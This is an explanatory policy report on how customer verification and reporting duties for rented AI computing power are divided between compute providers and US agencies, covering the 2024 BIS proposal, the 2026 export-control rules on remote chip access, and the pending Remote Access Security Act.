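# Dividing customer verification and reporting duties between compute providers and government agencies

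## What is customer verification for compute, and what tasks can be divided?

Customer verification for compute means finding out who rents computing power, and whether the company renting it out can safely and lawfully serve them. "Compute" means computing power, especially the specialized chips that train and run AI models. A compute provider is a company that rents it out, usually from data centers full of those chips. Policy writers mostly call the checks know-your-customer, or KYC, a term from banking. The US government began drafting rules of this kind in 2021, and much of the debate has been about how much of the checking a private company should do, and how much should be done by a government office or a third party whose check the company can use instead of its own.

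### Renting computing power

Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, linked by fast networks and running for months. Few developers can afford the chips and the building, power and cooling they need, so many rent. The main sellers are the big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that Google builds data centers for its own AI products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. A provider required to check its customers may therefore have to check a business partner or itself.

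The legal term for the raw form of the service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on commercial technology, defined it in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). IaaS is any service that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which the customer can run software it chooses. The provider controls the machines, while the customer controls the operating system and everything that runs on it. The provider bills for the chips, so it knows how many a customer has and for how long, but it ordinarily cannot look at the customer's code or data.

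A small customer can rent server time automatically, without speaking to anyone at the provider. NIST, the US standards agency, lists this on-demand self-service among the essential features of cloud computing. When BIS asked for comments on what providers collect before opening an account, it learned that the data vary, though providers normally want an email address and a payment method. By contrast, Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiation with a sales team, so the provider already knows a good deal about the buyer. Resellers complicate both cases because they rent compute from a cloud company and rent it out to others, whose identities the cloud company may never learn.

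### Why governments want to know who the customer is

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent access to them over the internet, and that no rule required US cloud companies to verify who their customers were. They opposed a blanket ban on such access, partly because rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

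A rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows that route. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

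Export controls also restrict named parties through the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to which sellers may not send specified US-controlled items without a license. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves changes to the list. BIS most commonly reviews license applications for these parties with a presumption of denial. It advises sellers to screen every party to a transaction against the list.

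Cyberattacks are an older worry. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Resellers that don't record their customers' identities make the hackers even harder to trace. An executive order of January 2021 therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign IaaS customers, and BIS published its proposal three years later.

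By then the proposal had gained another purpose. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. While the order was being prepared, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* said that if, for example, a company in the Middle East began building a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud, American authorities would get an early warning.

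These purposes require different checks. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a scheme against cyberattacks has to cover a huge number of small accounts, and it mainly gives investigators a name to trace after an attack. Oversight of large training runs concerns a handful of customers and depends on how much compute they use. For export controls, the deciding fact is often who owns the customer or where its parent company has its headquarters, and a customer can give its real name without revealing its owner. A division of duties that suits one purpose may suit the others poorly.

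### The model from banking

The Bank Secrecy Act, as extended by the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, requires US banks to identify their customers and the people behind them, assess the risk each poses, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor customers over time, and report suspicious activity. Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit.

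Private firms pay for nearly all of this system. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, while the 2024 federal budget allocated FinCEN $229 million. The estimate may be too high because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, but even a tenth of it would be about 18 times FinCEN's budget.

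The analogy to banking is limited because a bank can read the payments it processes, while a compute provider mostly sees how much computing power a customer uses. On the other hand, far fewer companies can host a very large training run than can offer a bank account, and few customers want to run one that large. Banking also shows how customers might evade reporting. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split theirs across accounts or days, which is known as structuring. An AI developer could try to split its use of computing power in the same way.

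### Five tasks

"Know your customer" (KYC) work can be divided into five tasks: collecting identity details, verifying them, assessing risk, deciding whether to serve the customer, and reporting or investigating. One organization doesn't have to do them all.

Collecting customer information is the simplest task. BIS proposed a minimum of name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses the customer connects from. Egan and Heim would ask much more of the few customers above a high threshold, including proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of each key person and beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the paperwork names someone else. BIS proposed counting anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of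 the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The customer has all this information and has probably already assembled most of it for its bank, while the provider starts with a fraction of it.

Verifying those details means checking them against a source the customer does not control, such as a company register or a passport authority's records. Governments hold most of these sources. Verification matters because, as Heim and colleagues warned, customers can fake much of what providers now collect, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. BIS would have let each provider choose its own methods, and it left out national identification numbers as too burdensome. It also proposed verifying only foreign customers, although providers would collect details from everyone to tell who was foreign. A foreign customer who passed for an American when giving those details would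 therefore have avoided verification.

Verification means confirming that a customer is who it claims to be, while risk assessment means determining whether that customer, or its planned use, is barred or dangerous. Part of the work is clerical, such as searching the public Entity List, but even this takes some judgment. For example, BIS tells sellers to treat "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in the same Hong Kong building as a match. The rest is harder, and the useful information is split between government agencies, which have intelligence on front companies and foreign militaries, and providers, which have usage records that are difficult to fake.

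A provider can tell roughly from those records whether a customer has enough chips, for long enough, to train a very large model. To identify the type of work, it has to guess from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy in research settings, but they doubt that this is good enough, since a 5 percent error rate could mean reporting innocent customers to a regulator. Whether providers or government agencies judge risk better is a separate dispute.

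Deciding whether to serve a customer requires the result of the assessment and a rule for acting on it. The provider can refuse an account, cap it, slow it down or close it. Only a government can require every provider to refuse a customer, or grant a license that settles the question in the customer's favor. Without a common rule, one provider's refusal may achieve little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer denied by one provider can spread its work over several others, or over several countries.

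The same problem affects the last task. A provider can report what it saw, and its records can help investigators trace an attack or a secret training run afterwards, but it sees only its own customers. Finding a developer who has split one project among four clouds requires comparing all four providers' records, and investigating it may require legal powers that no company has. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share customer information with each other, possibly using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common, but cautioned that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

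### Three ways to arrange them

Most proposals for dividing these tasks start from one of three arrangements. In the first, provider-run checks, the provider does nearly everything and reports to a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which cloud companies verify customers above a computing threshold, log their use, turn away the unverified and report suspicious activity, while regulators inspect the companies' files and systems. In the second, a government office checks each customer and sends the provider an answer, much as a federal system does for American gun dealers before they complete a sale. In the third, a public or private registrar checks customers once and keeps a register that every provider may consult. Using somebody else's check in place of one's own is called reliance. A register usually comes with a safe harbor, a rule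 that protects a provider from liability for a bad customer if it followed the required steps.

| Task | Provider-run checks | Government office | Register with safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect details | Provider | Provider or customer, for the office | Registrar, once per customer |
| Verify them | Provider | Office | Registrar |
| Assess risk | Provider, using official warning signs | Office | Registrar at entry; provider watches later use |
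| Serve or refuse | Provider, within the law | Office answers, provider carries it out | Provider, with protection if the customer is on the register |
| Report or investigate | Provider reports, regulator investigates | Office investigates, using provider records | Provider reports odd use, regulator investigates |

Real schemes mix these models. The 2024 BIS proposal was mainly provider-run, since each IaaS company would write its own customer identification program and the Commerce Department could inspect a written description of it. But American resellers could adopt the program of the cloud company they bought from, which is a form of reliance. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than the provider, could also decide to restrict accounts for a named foreign person or a whole foreign jurisdiction. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024),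 a law firm's memo, notes that the department asked which "safe harbor activities" might earn an exemption. That exemption would have depended on the provider's own security practices, whereas a register is evidence about the customer.

### The founding proposals

Microsoft and others had already backed KYC for cloud computing when Egan and Heim published the first detailed design in October 2023. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which they suggested setting at the level used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and complete the checks before the customer crossed it. They would collect and verify identities, keep records, and compare each customer with "high-risk" profiles. A new unit in the Commerce Department would write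 those profiles, set and revise the threshold, receive reports of matches, make spot checks and punish violations.

In March 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers, who would protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify, and enforce rules by limiting access. Verification here covers what customers are doing as well as who they are, so a provider might check a developer's account of its training run against the computing power it used. To limit the intrusion, providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Government would decide who may use computing power and at what scale, create a central authority in the Commerce Department, and police the providers. Heim and colleagues wanted extra scrutiny where a provider and an AI developer are one company or close partners, since both gain from hiding a violation.

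Both papers leave the first check with the provider, and most criticism has been of the checks themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that cloud KYC is incompatible with other regulation, particularly privacy law. Heim and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals far more than companies, and that the customers at this scale are companies. This answer works for usage records but less well for the home addresses and birth dates of beneficial owners, who are individuals.

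The other main objection is that customer verification doesn't reach everyone who runs a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews arguments that open-weight models weaken any control that depends on a small number of cloud providers, because anyone can download these models and run them elsewhere. It concludes that governing through cloud companies is necessary but insufficient. Cloud companies are still a natural place to check hackers who rent servers or a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips at once, but they can't check someone who runs a downloaded model on a few machines of their own.

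## What do US rules now ask of compute providers?

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires every US compute provider to identify its customers. BIS proposed such a rule in 2024 but seems never to have finalized it. Providers' current duties come from export controls on AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, those duties have applied to companies that run data centers abroad as well as companies that ship the chips. A provider's duties now depend largely on where its chips are and who owns its customers.

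| Measure | Standing in December 2026 | Who checks the customer | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 | Narrowed, still partly good | No check tied to renting compute | Nothing |
| IaaS proposal, January 2024 | Apparently never final | Provider and its foreign resellers | Yearly certification; reports of large foreign training runs |
| H200-class chips for China, January 2026 | In force | Chinese buyer screens its remote users | License application describing the buyer's procedures |
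| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Exporter checks the data center, which checks its customers | License applications; exporters' reports on some US-owned buyers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Left to later BIS rules | Left to later BIS rules |

### Why renting was not exporting

Export law deals with things that move. When a company supplies computing capacity over a network, the customer receives the result of a calculation, and the chip stays where it is. In January 2009, BIS concluded that the Export Administration Regulations, which it enforces, do not cover this service. It did so in an advisory opinion, its written view of how the rules apply to a set of facts, and it took the same position in 2014.

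BIS applied similar reasoning to software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS did not consider it an export when a foreigner ran a program on an American server, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

These opinions explain the gap Egan and Heim pointed to, where a Chinese company could rent a chip that nobody could ship to it without a license. Providers still had some legal exposure. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, notes that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, and that Americans may need a license from BIS or the Treasury's sanctions office to support certain activities. Those limits depend on what the customer does or whether sanctions cover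 it, and they don't create a general duty to find out who is renting.

Freshfields describes data center operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent advanced chips to companies in countries where the United States would not let the chips be shipped. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit for such counts. That would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. There is no official figure, partly because no one was required to collect the data.

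### The 2024 proposal

BIS could propose identity checks in January 2024 without withdrawing its opinions because the proposal relied on a different law. It was based on a 2021 executive order that used the president's emergency economic powers, which cover dealings with foreigners whether or not anything crosses a border.

Each provider's customer identification program would have had to set out how the provider would verify customers and how it would handle those it had not verified, including when it would refuse an account, what use it would allow while a check was pending, and when it would close an account it could not verify. Each year the provider would have certified to the Commerce Department that the program was in place, that it had reviewed the program in light of new services and threats, and that it had kept count of the customers it failed to verify. These certifications would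 have given Commerce a good deal of information about providers' procedures but almost none about individual customers.

The BIS proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own customer verification programs and American providers to police them. The provider would have kept a copy of each reseller's program and given it to Commerce within ten days of a request. It would have had 30 days to end its relationship with any reseller that had no working program or made no good-faith effort to stop abuse. BIS proposed to rely on providers because it could not easily inspect foreign resellers itself.

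The reports on foreign customers' training runs, which the October 2023 order called for, were the only part of the proposal that would have routinely sent customers' names to the government. A provider would have had 15 days to file each report, including the customer's details and facts about the run such as the estimated number of operations and the type of chip. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for a reportable model separately, and until it did, providers couldn't have known which runs to report. Providers do not usually see what a model can do, so the conditions would have had to depend on something they can count, such as chips and hours.

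A provider could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the identification duty if it ran an abuse-deterrence program, meaning a documented system for spotting, investigating and acting on warning signs of misuse. For a large cloud company with a security team, this could well have been cheaper than verifying every foreign customer. The exemption suited the goal of stopping hackers, because a hacker who passes an identity check with a stolen passport may still give himself away by what he does with the server. It was a poor fit for export controls, because a Chinese company training a model on rented chips does nothing that looks like abuse.

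BIS took comments on the proposal until the end of April 2024 and appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn it since. President Trump's revocation of the October 2023 order removed the instruction to require training reports, but it did not affect the 2021 order behind the identity checks. Providers can therefore treat the proposal as a guide to what Commerce once wanted, but it is not binding.

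### A buyer's own checks as a license condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then loosened controls with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule changed how BIS reviews applications to sell chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the change as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions. It adds that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time.

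BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Nvidia's published figures, so its TPP is about 15,840 (990 × 16). The January policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory speed is also below a set limit.

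Several of the conditions concern the goods. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a qualified laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch, and no company headquartered in China or another embargoed country may control that laboratory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

Another condition concerns remote access to the chips. BIS looks at the buyer's physical security and at the know-your-customer procedures it has adopted to keep out unauthorized users. The Chinese buyer, which may itself be a cloud company, verifies the users. The American seller gathers evidence that the buyer has a procedure, and BIS judges the procedure when it decides on the license.

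BIS gets little assurance from reading a description of how a company in China intends to screen its users, because it has few ways to find out whether the company keeps doing so. The company has a stronger commercial reason to comply, since a buyer that BIS catches letting in a barred user can expect trouble with its next license. That incentive depends on someone noticing the violation.

In the first half of 2026, US rules therefore treated buying a chip and renting one very differently. If a Chinese company bought an H200 for use in Shenzhen, the sale was subject to laboratory tests, a volume cap and a review of the supplier's customer checks. None of this applied if the company rented the chip in Johor, Malaysia.

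### Subsidiaries

Many Chinese technology groups have subsidiaries abroad, and a chip seller may deal only with the subsidiary. BIS issued guidance on the subsidiaries of China-headquartered companies on May 31, 2026. BIS said in November that, for physical shipments, a seller needs a license for advanced chips whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination. Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which covers China, including Hong Kong.

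This test determines what a seller has to look for, though the paperwork on an order may not show it. It also left a loophole until November, because a subsidiary that needed a license to buy chips could still rent them without one.

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that detour. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Like other US agency texts of late 2026, it follows an executive order in using "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. It is an interim final rule that took effect on publication, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

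Whether a seller needs a license to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a country now depends on the seller's "knowledge" of whom the data center will serve. BIS did not declare that renting is itself an export. The condition applies to customers that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews license applications case by case. Wiley reads the new rule as materially narrowing the old opinions while leaving them partly in place.

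In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a company's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A seller that declines to ask who will use 5,000 chips in a new data center cannot later claim ignorance, while a seller that asked carefully and was given a convincing lie has a much better defense. BIS also wrote that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", looking into direct and indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This inquiry goes further than the license test. A company headquartered in Tokyo with a large Chinese shareholder may need no license, but the provider has to look into the shareholder to be sure.

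### How much computing power counts

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. That equals about 760 H200s or H100s (15,840 each), 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s (36,000 each), or 2,400 of the older A100s (just under 5,000 each).

This is far below what the largest training runs use and less than half of an earlier threshold. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes an exception in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, that let any one buyer receive chips totaling 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

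TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim wanted a limit on total computation, set at about the level of GPT-4, which is commonly estimated at 2 × 10^25 operations. 760 H200s would need about ten months to do that much computation at full speed, and more like two years at the efficiency of real training runs. A Chinese customer could in principle do this without crossing the speed threshold. A limit on total computation would address that problem, but providers would have to keep a running count for every large customer, whereas they can check a limit on speed by looking at a contract.

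Splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping customers with parents in D:5 countries or Macau on separate computing capacity from everyone else. It also recommends that companies comment on how the aggregation works. One reason to do so is that the wording leaves unclear whether different customers are counted together. BIS refers to providing this much power to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary says "companies", so an operator with ten Chinese customers using 300 chips each may not know whether to combine them.

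Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat. The exemption makes the operator's task harder because it depends on how the customer uses the chips. An operator can check a customer's place of incorporation on a document, but to tell a recommender from a language model it has to trust the customer's account or guess from power draw and network traffic, the kind of inference Heim and colleagues thought too error-prone to rely on.

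### From exporter to operator to customer

If an American company sells 2,000 H200s to a data center operator in Norway, it has to find out before shipping whether the operator plans to rent more than about 760 of them to a company with a Chinese parent. Only the operator can answer, so the seller will ask about its customers, and the operator will have to ask them where their ultimate parent companies are located. If one customer is a reseller, it has to ask its own customers in turn, because the rule covers indirect access and computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company.

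A year later the operator takes on a start-up in Singapore that a Hangzhou group owns, and gives it 800 chips. The operator now needs a license, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty falls on whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. The seller is not liable if it did not know of such a plan when it shipped the chips. The rules apply even though a foreign manufacturer built the servers. US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but sellers cannot use that allowance here.

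The chain is weakest at the customer's end. A customer knows who owns it, but if the owner is a company in Hangzhou, the customer has a strong reason to name someone else. Each party further up the chain has less information than the one below and relies on what that party told it. The government is the furthest removed, and an operator that concludes it has no such customers doesn't need to apply for a license, so BIS never sees how it reached that conclusion.

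The provider has to judge only whether a customer is Chinese, as the rule defines it, and above the threshold. BIS judges whether the customer is dangerous when it decides on the license. This divides the work more clearly than the 2024 proposal, under which providers would have had to work out for themselves which training runs could help hackers.

### Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies

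Operators that provided this much computing power to such customers before November 19 must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule's text gives the 90 days to data centers with existing services, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported them as a grace period for pending chip sales. Chips already in transit have a separate, conditional 30-day allowance.

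This provision is hard to enforce by the usual means. In some cases the chips left the United States years ago, and the operator may have no American owner. BIS threatens to cut off future supply, but that matters mainly to companies that expect to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that rented to Chinese companies while the 2009 and 2014 opinions stood will say it did nothing that needed a license.

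### Five countries with a stricter rule

BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transactions.

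A Kuala Lumpur operator with no Chinese customers therefore needs a license for its chips, while an American cloud company building nearby does not. The exclusion removes only the license requirement based on destination. If the American company rents 800 H200s to a Hangzhou group's subsidiary, the remote access rule applies to it as to any other provider.

The reports are the closest thing in the November rule to the routine reporting that banks do, but they cover only the buyer of the chips, which is an American company or its subsidiary and probably the least worrying party in the chain. They do not identify who rents from that buyer. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

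### Chips that never leave the United States

BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to data centers overseas. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so a US provider that rents it to a Chinese company appears to be in roughly the same position as under the 2009 opinion, apart from sanctions and the other limits that Freshfields lists. Perhaps the oddest result is that foreign operators have to find out who owns their large customers, while the US industry that the 2024 proposal was aimed at has no equivalent duty for its domestic data centers.

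The *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House version defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a license for the service itself and punish companies that provided it without one, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

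The bill would also lower the degree of fault needed for a breach. Its definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", while the November rule depends on knowledge. Under a negligence standard, a provider that suspected nothing could be in breach because it checked carelessly. The bill doesn't change the standard for criminal liability. It sets no identity checks, thresholds or reporting requirements, which would come in later BIS regulations. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about those regulations but wouldn't need their approval.

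The proposed Act's firmer legal footing may matter as much as its wider reach. The 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. An operator in Norway that has just signed a new customer could argue that it transferred nothing, since the chips are in the same racks and it still owns them. The proposed Act would make that argument irrelevant for any service BIS chose to control.

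Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. At the end of July, Freshfields reported that a Senate vote was still pending and that the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. A news report that Senator Banks's office republished as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three other chip bills as bound for the Senate's version of the defense bill. There is no sign that the Remote Access Security Act has become law since, and BIS based the November rule on the 2018 Act as it stands.

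### Objections on cost and scope

Industry has successfully opposed broad chip rules before. After companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The November rule is narrower. It covers customers based on where their parent company is headquartered, while the older rule would have put most of the world under a licensing system, and it exempts recommender systems and American buyers. Companies also object that it is an interim final rule, which binds them before they can comment. BIS answers that the control is a "logical extension" of the license requirement that already applied to physical shipments.

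The cost of checking customers is easier to defend above the threshold than below it. At, say, $2.50 an hour per chip, 760 H200s cost a customer about $17 million a year. A provider negotiates a contract of that size in person and can afford to trace the customer's owners. It cannot ignore smaller customers, since several of them may belong to one Chinese group, but it can concentrate on those that together could reach 760 chips. That list is far shorter than the one the 2024 proposal would have produced. The complaint about cost had more force against that proposal, which would have made providers sort foreign accounts from domestic ones down to the cheapest server.

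The sharper dispute is about which services the Act should cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, and only for customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS objects that a company denied raw computing could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the operating system and training tools, and it recommends covering such platforms too. The House text is much broader and appears to cover finished software used over the internet, which could include AI models.

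The government has already tried to control access to models without such a law. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS notes that the letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users, and that it was unclear whether these covered people who only use a model online. Anthropic shut off access anyway. Cloud companies can cite this as evidence of how far an agency may stretch a vague power. IAPS instead concludes that Congress might do better to grant the power openly and set its limits. It would also confine the Act to items on the Commerce Control List, the government's published list of controlled goods, software and technology. A provider of ordinary office software would then be little affected, but a company selling access to an advanced model might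 have to check its users as a compute provider does.

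## Who is better placed to judge a customer's risk, the provider or the government?

Under the November rule, the provider finds out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent, and BIS decides whether to allow it. There are good arguments for giving either side more of the work. Providers know how a customer pays and uses its chips, and they can close an account in minutes. Governments have intelligence and legal powers that companies lack, and a customer they turn away can complain to someone.

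In a hypothetical order, a company registered in Singapore asks a Malaysian-owned provider in Johor for 1,000 H200-class chips for six months to train a language model for banks in Southeast Asia. Its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands. Its only director is a local professional who sits on the boards of dozens of other firms, which proves little, since Singapore requires a resident director and many honest foreign companies hire one. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the order is worth about $11 million. It is over the November threshold, so the provider needs a license if the customer's ultimate parent is in China but not if it is in Jakarta, and the provider can't tell which from the paperwork.

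### What the provider knows

The provider has the customer's contract and payment details from the start. Once the work begins, it can also see where the customer's engineers log in from and whether the load resembles training. Providers already collect much of this information for billing and operations, and they use it to catch fraud. Heim and colleagues point out that some laws already require providers to find and report child sexual abuse material, so the larger ones have staff who investigate customers. If the engineers log in from Hangzhou on the first day, the provider can pause the job the same day and ask why.

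The provider can't see a good deal of what its customers do. Heim and colleagues note that usage records may reveal a large training run but can't show what data the model learns from. They hope that "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip runs the program and can provide evidence of what it ran, will one day let customers prove facts about their data without revealing it. For now, the provider in Johor has only the customer's word that the model is for banks. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means.

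Customers can hide who owns them more easily than they can hide their usage. Tan writes that a customer can split its work between data centers, hide its owner behind an anonymous shell company, and hide its login address behind a virtual private network. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a similar weakness in the 2024 proposal. Providers would have had to take the customer's word about things like safety testing and past security breaches, and it was unclear whether officials could judge risk from the answers.

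Suppose the provider alone decides whether to accept a Virgin Islands company as a customer. It asks who owns the company and receives a signed declaration naming a Singapore resident, with a copy of her passport. The provider can check that the passport is genuine, but it cannot compel anyone to show whether she controls the company or is only lending her name. If the compliance staff accept the declaration, they may be serving a Chinese customer whose paperwork looks sound. If they refuse it, an honest company may lose its order because its structure looks odd, and it will probably never learn why. Few people outside the provider would notice either mistake.

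### What the government knows

An official in Washington could search intelligence on front companies, old license applications and shipping records for the director's name, and could ask Singapore for help. Most important, a government office could see that the same company had ordered another 1,000 chips from a provider in Indonesia, but only if every provider reported its large customers. No US rule now requires that, so this advantage is mostly theoretical.

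Intelligence agencies also know far more about established targets than about new ones. If someone set up the Singapore company three weeks ago, a search may return nothing, and a provider could easily mistake "no adverse information" for approval. The government can't see how the chips are used unless somebody tells it. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but that does not help much with a Malaysian provider.

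This surveillance power gives the government a reason not to block some customers. Tan reports an argument that American intelligence can monitor the progress of Chinese developers who rent from US clouds, and would lose that ability if they moved elsewhere. The value of this monitoring is unclear, but an agency that considered it might approve a customer that a cautious provider would refuse, and could not explain why.

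Reuters journalists uncovered one well-known case by searching Chinese procurement documents, without help from a provider or an agency. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Shenzhen University, which is linked to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, although US rules barred the sale of those chips to China. The August 2024 Reuters report said that the university had bought the service through an intermediary for about $28,000.

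The article argues from this case that providers should verify customers and report them to the government. The case supports a duty to check, but it is weaker evidence about who would judge well. Amazon had no such duty, because BIS did not treat renting as exporting, so nobody knows what Amazon's staff would have found if they had looked. A report to the government might have named only the intermediary. The evidence was in public documents, which officials could have read as easily as Amazon's staff or a reporter. The $28,000 would also have paid for only about ten chips for a month at $4 an hour per chip, which is far below the November threshold and probably below any threshold meant for large AI training.

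### Who answers for a refusal

A customer refused by a provider usually cannot appeal, since a provider can turn away customers for almost any commercial reason. Government refusals involve more procedure. BIS publishes the names on the Entity List with a reason for each addition, and a listed company can ask the committee that runs the list to remove it.

This accountability has limits. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that loses in the administrative process has few further options. Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that other governments might resent an American power to order a cloud company to cut off their firms without a clear account of how officials decide. A Singapore company refused by BIS would know who was responsible, but it might learn no more about the evidence than if the provider had refused it.

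### Revenue and blame

The provider in Johor loses $11 million if it turns the customer down, and the salesperson probably loses a commission. If the provider accepts the customer and is wrong about the risk, the penalty is uncertain and may come years later, and only if someone finds out. Larger contracts make accepting more tempting. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

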